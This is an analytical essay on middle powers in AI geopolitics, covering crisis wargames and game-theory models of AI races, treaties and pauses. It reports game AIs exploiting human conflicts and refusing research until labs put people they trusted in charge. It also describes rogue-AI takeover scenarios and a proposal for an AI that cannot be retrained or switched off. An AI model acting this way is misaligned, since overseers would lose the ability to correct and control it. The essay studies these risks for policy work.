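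A good argument for counting this way is that once AIs do most of the research and persuasion, a faction with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many workers. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe has nearly 5 percent of the world's AI compute, which by this measure would put it close to the minor AIs on the sidelines. It might also depend on the major AIs for advice. The participant concluded that, beyond a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance needs AI advisers, and in this session the AIs exploited any conflict between humans. A European government that used American models would have to wonder whose interests its adviser served. The participant is not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the game.

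But counting compute doesn't show who can interrupt its use. During a power struggle at an American laboratory, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. The United Arab Emirates and other countries that host foreign data centres could try to use their physical access by occupying one, although the owner might be able to disable the system remotely first. In another session, the American AI refused to continue research on more capable models until the laboratories put people it trusted in charge. Its refusal mattered because the laboratories needed its work immediately. A chip supplier would want the laboratories to depend on it in the same way.

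Counting existing compute also leaves out who can make more. At one point in Optimal China, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. Taiwan became more important because each month of its chip production was now a larger share of what was left. For example, if the world's compute equals 24 months of production by Taiwan's factories, one more month adds about 4 percent. If strikes destroy three quarters of that compute but leave the factories intact, a month's production adds about 17 percent.

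The participant notes that this could happen without a war, for instance if a much more efficient type of AI needed a new kind of chip. Companies would then have to replace much of their hardware, and whoever could make the new chips would gain leverage within months. Taiwan might have bargained with both sides at this point, but the participant did not list it among the roles.

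## Crisis exercises for officials in Washington, Europe and Canada

In RAND's crisis exercises on American policy, the players are usually all on the same side, unlike in the AI Futures Project's exercise, where they face an opponent. They advise the US president during an AI emergency and often want help from allies whom nobody represents. RAND Europe has since had senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France manage a similar simulated crisis, and the Canadian government has co-hosted a scenario exercise in Ottawa. These officials know their own governments much better than a facilitator could, but they still have to guess what other governments would do.

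### RAND's Day After AGI series

RAND used its "Day After" exercise format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of the information-systems exercise, set during a conflict pitting Iran against the United States and its allies. RAND now has a series called Day After AGI, whose sessions last two hours and require no preparation, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025).

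Between 10 and 16 people usually play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them on the crisis, the players discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared and recommend a course of action. In the second turn they receive further news, usually bad, and repeat the process. Some groups then discuss what the government could have done before the crisis. The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, and the rest of the world stays as it is today except where the scenario changes it.

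By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later put the number of sessions in the hundreds and listed international partners among the people the games prepare. Foreign officials may therefore have taken part in some sessions, but they would not necessarily have played their own governments.

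Players can recommend almost anything, but nobody rules on whether it would work. RAND writes both turns in advance, so advice given in the first has little or no effect on the second. Allies are part of the background in this design because the scenario sets their behaviour or the players assume it.

### What American players want from allies

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading US company then tells the government that it has reached what it regards as AGI, and asks for support. In the six runs described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players disagreed about whether to believe the technical claims and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow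 down China's. Others worried more about safety and were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

Predd and colleagues mention no allies in their key takeaways, but both approaches would affect allies. Slowing China down would probably require tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments would have to enforce some of them. A player on an all-American committee can recommend such controls without learning what the Dutch government would want in return. An understanding with Beijing might alarm Taiwan, which no player represents either.

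Allies matter more in Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players do not know who is responsible. A week later they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through the world's digital systems and are taking over factories.

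Players in the four runs recommended very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so they gave high priority to identifying the attacker quickly.

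All four groups concluded in the second turn that they needed international cooperation, and that it would be difficult to arrange in the time available. They wanted diplomatic plans and a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications networks that governments would use to coordinate. Players also realised that many of the robots they wanted to switch off might be imported, in which case they would need help from foreign manufacturers.

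Real allies might have been much harder to coordinate than the players assumed. Japan and Taiwan would have had strong opinions about an American mobilisation against China based on an uncertain attribution. A government whose networks were under attack might have had evidence pointing to a different attacker. Since no ally in the exercise could refuse, bargain or offer better information, the players never had to decide which request mattered most or what they would give in return.

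Fewer of the players were also officials than the format suggests. Smith and colleagues' participant figures for the four runs add up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former US officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. The other players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the report is partly evidence of what American analysts think their government would need.

In a third scenario, Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. An outbreak can start anywhere, so early warning often depends on a foreign health ministry reporting it promptly. If that ministry expects other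 countries to close their borders in response, it has a reason to wait. An American committee can easily overlook this problem, but a player representing the foreign government would probably raise it early on.

### Three cabinets and a national champion

In the European exercises, middle powers' own officials played members of a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. There was one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior government policymakers in each. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the findings on 1 July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

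In the crisis, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor appears with an equally capable open-weight model that has few safety constraints.

The scenario gives each cabinet its own frontier model, which makes the government stronger than it would be in most real crises. In France, FlowGPT could plausibly be a future Mistral product, but the Netherlands has no comparable developer. If criminals were misusing an American model, a Dutch cabinet would have no subsidy to threaten to withdraw, and it might learn about the problem late, as Australia did when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal.

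The scenario suits governments considering whether to fund a national champion. In the exercise, having a champion created a conflict of interest, because the ministers who had to restrain the company belonged to the government that had promoted it. Advocates of European AI usually stress instead that it would reduce dependence on the United States.

### How the open-weight rival removed the government's leverage

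In the first turn, the government could act through FlowGPT's developer, though the cabinet might have disagreed about how hard to press it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can see who uses the model, close accounts and change its safeguards. It also has a reason to listen to a government that provides funding and contracts.

An open-weight model removes that point of control, because its developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The table below compares the two kinds of model in general terms and does not report findings from the three sessions.

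| Government measure | Turn one: FlowGPT | Turn two: open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude criminals | The developer closes their accounts | Users need no account |
| Monitor misuse | The developer searches its records | Nobody has a record of what runs on private machines |
| Improve safeguards | The developer changes the model for all users | Users can keep an old copy or remove its safeguards |
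| Use public money as pressure | The developer could lose funding and contracts | The rival may receive neither |
| Warn hospitals and repair weak systems | Reduces the damage | Still reduces the damage |

The rival also makes restricting FlowGPT itself less worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use FlowGPT for 80 attacks a week and that strict controls would prevent 60 of them. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, nine in ten of those 60 attacks might go ahead with that model instead, so the controls would prevent only six a week. They would cost the national champion at least as much as before, since its legitimate customers could switch to the rival too.

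Open-weight models are a useful hedge against foreign suppliers, but in the second turn the officials' own government could not switch off the rival either. Its remaining options were mostly defensive, such as finding out which hospitals and power companies were most exposed and helping them.

### What the cabinets disagreed about

Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so a cabinet has to decide how fast or widespread the attacks must become before they count as a crisis. The officials concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance.

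The most damaging attacks can be hard to recognise early. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a worm that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a kill switch. If ministers are called together only after damage is confirmed, they might meet too late to respond to an attack that spreads in hours, but if early warnings are enough, they could be meeting every week.

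The cabinets also had to decide how firmly to deal with FlowGPT's developer. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it had chosen to support. It also meant accepting the political and economic consequences of opposing what ministers had called a strategic asset. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, an American player decides whether to help an AI company go faster.

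In the scenario, ministers had no trustworthy way to check how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments from its developer. The officials wanted independent technical capacity, and wanted governments to use funding and procurement to get more information from developers. The scenario led them towards this conclusion by leaving them without a reliable test. The conclusion also suits the AI Security Institute, which tests models and helped develop the exercises.

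Recent events nevertheless suggest that the problem is real. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 without releasing it publicly, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released its findings six days after the announcement. The institute has £360 million in government backing, whereas its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe has the legal authority to regulate such models but lacks an equivalent body that companies and security agencies trust to test them.

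Germany may be starting to fill this gap. Grimm reports in *Getting frontier access* that its National Security Council announced an AI Security Institute. But money and staff do not guarantee access to foreign models, as Britain learned in September when the White House briefly insisted on reviewing new American models first. If the exercise involved a foreign developer, even a well-equipped German institute might have no model to test.

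There was also a dispute about whether to keep intelligence about the attacks within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with possible adversaries. A small group protects secret sources and makes it less likely that the attackers will learn what the government knows. Wider sharing could help a distant country shut down a server that criminals are using against Rotterdam or Marseille. Chatham House likewise considers technical authority, trusted information and back channels, including those between governments and companies, essential in a cyber crisis.

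The officials agreed more easily on practical matters. They found specific instructions to the organisations most at risk more useful than a general warning or saying nothing. To protect critical infrastructure, some proposed restricting access to the AI model, while others wanted to simulate attacks on important systems. The officials noticed that their national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were, so ministers could not decide which to protect first. They also considered how to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to build lasting institutions.

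These gaps in domestic preparation are probably the most reliable findings. Senior officials are well placed to know whether their government has a list of vulnerable hospitals or thresholds and plans for public warnings, and the answer does not depend on what Washington or Beijing does. The officials' conclusions about international cooperation are weaker evidence. They thought negotiations were too slow during the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly, but no foreign government had a player who could agree to such an arrangement or explain the delays.

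The American and European players both wanted faster ways to analyse AI models, better protection for infrastructure and plans written before a crisis. The Americans also discussed military mobilisation and counterattacks on the rogue AI, up to the use of electromagnetic pulse weapons. This difference may reflect the scenarios rather than national attitudes to force, because the Americans faced a machine that was seizing factories, while the Europeans faced criminals misusing a commercial product. RAND would have to give both governments the same scenario to compare them fairly.

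### Ottawa's five futures

Participants in the Canadian exercise discussed possible futures rather than acting as a cabinet. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa for a full day on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the scenarios and summarises what each group said.

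They built the scenarios from three uncertainties about AI in 2030. AI progress could follow one of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably, and the frontier might have many developers, two, or a single leader. From the 30 possible combinations, they selected five scenarios, mostly extreme ones that they thought governments were neglecting. They consider it highly unlikely that people could control superintelligence by 2030, but because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, they included two scenarios in which it happens.

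The last column in the table below is a judgement about how much Canada could do by itself and does not come from the workshop.

| Scenario for 2030 | What has happened | Main response proposed | What Canada could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has barely improved but is more reliable and widely used | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences | Most of it |
| Precarious Precipice | AI outperforms people at many tasks but falls short of AGI | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation | Support displaced workers, though foreign developers still set the pace |
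| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states control superintelligence | Cooperate to reduce the risk of war | Offer to host talks or help verify an agreement |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Cooperate to make it serve humanity | Very little once the system exists |
| Rogue superintelligence | Nobody can control the most advanced AI | Cooperate to stop anyone from building it | Prepare backups and disconnected networks |

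Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not mention a Canadian frontier developer in any of these futures, although in AI Stall, companies in most countries have caught up with the leaders. In one version of Hypercompetition, two American companies, two Chinese ones and one in an unnamed country each control a superintelligence. When states control the systems instead, Europe and the Middle East have unfinished projects. The group discussing Precarious Precipice saw a danger that middle powers, which include Canada, would be caught between competing blocs.

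Participants were also willing to consider opposing the United States. One group considered a future in which the only superintelligence is American. They expected a single company's chief executive to have ultimate control and saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would strike before the American lead grew too large. They suggested responses including diplomatic and economic sanctions on whoever owned or controlled the system. In the group that considered a Chinese superintelligence, some participants called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".

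Sanctions against an American AI company would be a remarkable step for Canada, whose largest trading partner is the United States. A player representing Washington could have responded by threatening Canadian exports or access to American models. The group would then have had to decide whether it still wanted sanctions, and which allies it needed to persuade first. With no opposing players in the workshop, the group could recommend sanctions without testing the idea.

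Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main recommendation is that governments prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They want states to limit AI that could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, and to decide where automation should stop, for instance in the launch of nuclear weapons. They also want a ban on developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. These are their own conclusions from the workshop and the wider literature, and not every participant necessarily agreed.

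The report divides policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which address a particular danger. A cautious government would normally carry out the first group and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to start both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the burden of acting now would be small compared with the harm it might prevent.

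This advice is harder for Canada to follow than for the United States. Canada could expand its monitoring of AI incidents, protect whistleblowers and keep copies of essential information offline. But most of the bets against superintelligence are agreements that work only if the countries with the leading developers join. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise this and suggest that if the AI powers will not cooperate yet, other governments should lay the groundwork for agreements those powers could join later. Britain is attempting something similar with its proposed Manchester Compact.

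The workshop could not show which terms would attract Washington or Beijing. Canadian officials might spend two years drafting an inspection system and then find that neither great power would allow foreign inspectors into its data centres. Two players instructed to represent the United States and China could at least have told the group which parts of a draft they would reject.

### Adding other governments

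The Centre for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, has tried adding an opponent to a one-government exercise. In its *Red Kraken* exercise, members of Congress from both parties played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played the Chinese government. Unlike a script, the agent could respond to the Americans' moves. The exercise still left out allies, who have to decide whether to support Washington, what to ask for and how much of their own intelligence to reveal.

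In November 2025, CSDS, a research centre in Brussels, held an exercise there in which experts played the US, ten European governments, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, along with China, Russia and the leaders of the EU and NATO. In the scenario, China gradually cuts Taiwan off and then attacks it. Szatkowski, Manea and colleagues (2025) report in *Europe’s Taiwan Dilemma* that the American players proposed tariffs on Chinese goods early on. Britain supported the tariffs, but Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Romania wanted the European Commission to study the effects on each sector first, partly because they worried about chip supplies.

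An all-American committee never receives that sort of reply. The Brussels players also had to deal with uninvited requests. When the blockade tightened, Taiwan asked European states to consider recognising it as a country, which the EU could not do without dividing its members and provoking Beijing. Officials playing only the German cabinet would not have faced this problem unless the scenario's author had thought of it.

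The exercise offers little evidence about control over AI, however. Chips featured mainly as something Europe might lose, and Taiwan reduced its own chip production to save electricity. The published account records no attempt by the Dutch, Japanese or South Korean players to withhold equipment, materials or memory. The players were also experts estimating what governments would do, whereas RAND Europe had officials who might have to advise a real cabinet.

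RAND Europe could combine the two approaches by running its three cabinets at the same time. If FlowGPT were French, the German and Dutch cabinets would have to decide whether to trust what Paris told them about it. The French cabinet would have reason to protect its national champion, and the Dutch might ask London for an independent test. The cabinets would then negotiate over sharing intelligence, and the French could offer a full account of the attacks if their neighbours promised not to ban the model. The exercise would need about as many officials as RAND Europe has already recruited, with each cabinet in its own room and a few facilitators to carry messages.

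## Written models of middle-power strategy

Other researchers use no players and work out on paper what states would do, starting from stated assumptions. Readers can check every step, which is hard to do with a facilitator's improvised ruling. But without players to suggest moves the author hadn't considered, a state such as South Korea has only the options the author thought of.

### The Vassal's Wager

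The bleakest of these models comes from Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They assume that governments fail to agree on any way of preventing dangerous AI development, and then argue in four steps:

1. Access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly decides which states prevail. This should make a future of fast AI progress easier to predict than most, because one factor outweighs all the others.
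2. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest. Its lead can only grow, until it has a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. Middle powers cannot compete in this race or stop it by themselves. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a great power by withholding supplies, but it would probably build its own supply chain within "a handful of years".
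4. A middle power may therefore back one great power and hope that it wins. Amadori and colleagues call this the "Vassal's Wager".

They expect the race to end with one great power dominant, with humans losing control of AI, or with a major war. War becomes likely if the trailing side sees it is about to lose for good, because this is its last chance to attack the leader's AI programme.

Some middle powers have nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them against dangerous AI research. Amadori and colleagues doubt this would work, because the red line would be vague and the punishment could not start small. A French president, for example, would have to threaten nuclear war over a training run that the US government might deny was taking place.

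The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier steps succeed, the chance that all four happen is their product, 0.16, or about one in six.

| Assumption changed | Chance that the wager pays off |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| No risk of a major war | 0.20 |
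| Patron has a 0.9 chance of winning | 0.29 |
| Patron has a 0.9 chance of respecting its ally | 0.29 |
| Ally's help raises the chance of winning to 0.6, but faster work cuts the chance of keeping control to 0.6 | 0.14 |

The last row shows that an ally may worsen its own odds by helping its patron if the patron uses the extra chips to race faster rather than to be more careful.

The wager may still be reasonable with a 0.16 chance of success, since other strategies may be no better. A neutral country also needs the great powers to avoid war and someone to keep control of the AI. If each of these has a 0.8 chance, and the winner, whichever side it is, has a 0.25 chance of respecting neutral countries, neutrality also has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.16 chance of success. An ally has better odds than a neutral country only if its patron would treat it better than a neutral, or if the rival might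 spare it too.

Chatham House also describes alignment with a patron as a bet, and advises countries that make it to put the terms in writing and keep a way out. This advice is sensible while the patron still needs its allies. According to Amadori and colleagues, a country would have no recourse against a patron with superintelligence, so a written guarantee would then hold only as long as the patron chose to honor it.

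They are less confident about a future in which AI progress levels off before AI can automate research. Middle powers would still be vulnerable, because American or Chinese companies might automate much of their economies and leave their governments with less to bargain with.

### A treaty that starts without the great powers

The same group has since designed a treaty that middle powers could begin without American or Chinese help. It aims to pressure every other state into accepting limits on AI development and inspections to enforce them. For the limits, it relies on work such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe AI.

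Members would put pressure on outsiders in several ways:

- They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and stop buying AI services from them.
- If a state did increasingly dangerous research outside the agreement, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.
- In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Many governments would probably consider this a misuse of international law.

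Members would agree on the red lines and penalties in advance and impose each penalty together. Outsiders would then know what to expect, and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition. The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.

Those thresholds measure size better than leverage. Together, the European Union and India would roughly meet both, since the Union has about 17 percent of world GDP and India has more than a sixth of the world's people. But they would lack Taiwan's chip factories and South Korea's memory chip production. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work, argues that an agreement can succeed without every country, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A threshold based on chip production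 would fit that argument better, though it would let Taiwan decide almost alone whether the treaty took effect.

The treaty's designers hope to use the rivalry between the great powers. As the coalition grows, either great power could badly weaken the other by joining, and whichever stayed out would face isolation. This strategy could work if it happens early. The designers acknowledge that once American or Chinese leaders think superintelligence is close, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

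One critic objected that Washington would not have to retaliate against the whole coalition, because it could make offers or threats to each member separately until some left. One of the designers agreed that the first version did not deal with this and suggested heavy penalties for members that leave, but thought the main protection would be governments that truly fear superintelligence. Few governments have shown that much conviction so far. In one AI Futures Project session, Brazil was too afraid of Washington even to endorse a Chinese proposal.

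### Coalition as a stag hunt

A government may think a coalition is worthwhile and still stay out because it expects others to stay out. Babic and Wong (2026) argue that competition over AI resembles a stag hunt more than a race. In this game theory model, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits catches nothing.

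The table applies this to the Netherlands and Japan, which can take a joint position on exports of chipmaking equipment or make separate deals with Washington. The numbers are invented, and the Dutch payoff comes first.

| | Japan joins | Japan deals alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Netherlands deals alone** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither country gains by changing its choice alone, whether both join the coalition or both deal alone. They can therefore get stuck dealing alone even though both would prefer the coalition. The Dutch should join if they think Japan is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

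Larger coalitions need more trust. Suppose five governments must all join, and each decides independently. A Dutch minister should join only if each of the other four is at least 84 percent likely to, because the chance that all four join is then about 50 percent (0.84⁴). If Washington raises the payoff from its separate deal from 2 to 3, the threshold rises to 93 percent. If it offers 5, trust no longer helps, because every government does better taking the deal whatever the others do.

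The treaty takes effect only once enough governments have signed, which partly solves this problem. Until then, a government gives up little by signing, and its signature shows the others that it is willing to take part. But this threshold does not stop the United States from improving its offers once the treaty is in force and members have begun to bear its burdens.

Middle powers already seem closer to the lower right of the table. Brookings observes that, despite growing doubts about American reliability, they still gather around an American framework, Pax Silica, because they have not built a complementary one of their own.

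In Policy Prompt's *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*, Babic acknowledges that middle powers have a coordination problem, but thinks their interests overlap more than they realise. Wong adds that they can cooperate without unity on the few issues where they agree, just as members of the CPTPP trade pact and the BRICS group do. This is good advice because, by the arithmetic above, a deal among three countries on one subject takes far less trust than a general alliance.

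Babic and Wong also think unconventional alliances could give middle powers new bargaining power. They point to Saudi Arabia's energy, specialised AI companies in France and Israel, and India's supply of engineers. These countries have useful things to trade with each other, but a government that depends on American chips may gain more from a separate deal with Washington than from the coalition, in which case its choice is not a stag hunt.

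### Davidson's two-stage plan

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, starts from a future almost as lopsided as the one that worries Amadori and colleagues. He thinks American companies would probably develop superintelligence first, and the United States might eventually produce 99 percent of world GDP. But he considers the contest with China uncertain enough that the United States needs its allies. He therefore argues that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should help the United States and secure continued access to the best AI in return.

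In the plan's first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as possible. They would demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres, buy stakes in AI companies, and use AI so widely that a company would lose a lot of business by cutting them off. They would also invest in factories, robots, batteries and chips, which become more valuable when there is plenty of AI to run them. Davidson does not recommend that they build their own frontier models.

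If the United States refused access, Davidson thinks only China could offer these countries an alternative. They would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China rather than to the United States. Davidson admits that this is far outside current politics. Taiwan could hardly make a threat to do this believable while it depends on American protection.

For a later crisis, Davidson goes further and proposes "kill switches" that would let allies disable American data centres if they lost access to the AI running there. A government that believed it was close to permanent dominance would be very reluctant to accept these switches.

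Access might be enough to keep a middle power prosperous if AI companies capture only a modest share of the value that AI creates and most of the other things needed to create that value are outside the United States. Suppose AI adds $100 billion of value, AI companies keep 30 percent, and 60 percent of the rest goes to factories, workers and brands abroad. Foreign countries receive $42 billion. If AI companies keep 80 percent instead, they receive only $12 billion. Competition between several AI companies would help keep the companies' share down.

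The second stage is insurance in case the first fails. Middle powers would demand that American superintelligence be unable to help the United States attack them or violate their sovereignty. In the optimistic case, Washington gives up little, because it can still grow as rich as it likes. But the promise is binding only if Washington cannot retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would permanently give a machine a great deal of power. Davidson accepts that this may seem insane to Americans and would be very hard to verify. A time limit, such as two years, could soften the demand, and the allies' control of chip supplies might matter more after it expired.

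Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits to bias, also considers whether stronger middle powers would be good for everyone else. They could provide insurance against political failure in America and might press the great powers to slow down, but they could also make war more likely or give more countries a reason to race.

### Where the two arguments part

The treaty's members would stop buying AI services from countries outside it, while Davidson wants middle powers to use as much American AI as they can. A government would find it very hard to follow both plans, so it matters which plan's assumptions are right.

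Amadori and colleagues' argument depends on the leader's advantage continuing to grow, but so far it often has not. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes a "rubber band" effect in which open models catch up with the frontier within months, and calls it the main way that second-tier states get advanced AI. It warns that the effect may not last, because leading companies are trying harder to protect their models from imitation. These companies could also keep their best models for their own research. The past record is therefore weak evidence about the period Amadori and colleagues have in mind, when AI does most of the research.

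Babic rejects the idea of a race for different reasons. On *Policy Prompt*, he points out that the mathematics behind AI is well known and that the contest has no clear finish line, unlike the race to the Moon. The second point fits today's products, but superintelligence would be a finish line if it gave its first owner a decisive advantage.

The evidence from 2026 is less favourable to Davidson on access. The American directive in June led Anthropic to suspend two models for all its users, even though the company lost business as a result. Equal commercial terms would not have protected a British customer. Contractual access is also less secure than a factory or power station on a country's own territory, although the factory or power station may lose value without AI to run it.

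The two sides also disagree about what happens when a country comes to depend on American AI. Davidson argues that widespread use makes it costly for companies to leave. Amadori and colleagues expect a country to lose its bargaining power once foreign companies have automated its economy. Both can be true, but a break would probably hurt the country more, since a company can survive losing one national market. Kenya is adopting AI more cautiously. As Wong explains on *Policy Prompt*, Kenyan developers adapt foreign models such as Llama with Swahili and other local data, for uses like farming and health care. With an open model like Llama, they can keep their copy if the supplier changes its terms.

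The third disagreement is about how quickly a great power could replace its foreign suppliers. Export restrictions do encourage substitution. Bennett School (2026) recounts how South Korea built up its own industry after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals in 2019. But chemicals are probably much easier to replace than lithography machines. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, is interviewing former American and Dutch officials to find out whether controlling a chokepoint gives a country leverage.

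Even if "a handful of years" is right, how much that delay matters depends on how fast AI develops. If superintelligence is two years away, a three-year interruption in chip supply would cover the whole race and give suppliers a great deal of leverage, whereas the great powers would have time to replace them if AI develops over 20 years. Amadori and colleagues expect rapid progress, so they may be dismissing chip suppliers' leverage too readily. But a great power could stockpile chips before a dispute, and it could keep using those already in its data centres.

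Leicht has considered whether allied democracies could avoid dependence by building frontier models together. Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht, reports an estimated cost of about $500 billion over four years. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford that, but they would have to borrow for a project with no business case, and Washington could pressure them throughout. Leicht thinks the joint project probably will not happen. The fallback is for these countries to own what remains scarce once intelligence is cheap, which is close to Davidson's first stage. The United States would still have a reason to rebuild its own industry and stop buying from them.

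### When would a great power choose to pause?

The treaty's designers want to force a pause, but a great power might also want one for its own safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to work out when that would happen in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each decides once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe.

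Pausing is safe but slow. Racing is faster, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues base this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely.
- 1 − *W* for losing to a rival that keeps control, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- −*C* for both states if either loses control of its AI. If *C* is more than 1, that disaster outweighs the benefit of winning.

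The model also includes *σ*, which represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and the gap in capability between the states. If the states are equally capable, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, each has a 50 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 percent chance.

Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

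*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1.

It should pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1.

These formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Conditions | Smallest *C* for pausing if the rival pauses | Smallest *C* for pausing even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage: *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
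| More uncertainty: *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". If *C* is above 8.9 ("Safe Harmony"), each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values ("Trust"), each will pause if it expects the other to, so this is another stag hunt, now between the great powers. With *C* = 3, for example, a state gets 0.50 if both pause, 0.33 if it races alone, −0.03 if both race and −0.19 if it pauses alone.

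In the fourth situation, "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard keeps racing. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner prefers to pause and protect its lead. The laggard still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

Other researchers disagree about which situation the world is in. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that would make the United States want to race also imply a high risk of war and loss of control. RAND concludes from its own model that states will have reasons to speed up until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. These conclusions are compatible if leaders do not yet think *C* is very large. Roussel and colleagues agree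 that the room for a pause looks limited now, but think it is growing.

Roussel and colleagues' model has two players and no middle powers. They justify this on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. They suggest a version with more players, which they expect would make a pause harder, but those players would also be trying to build superintelligence. The Netherlands, by contrast, could slow the others down without racing itself. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a model of how AI affects national power, but it has a similar limitation because it concentrates on one state and its adversary.

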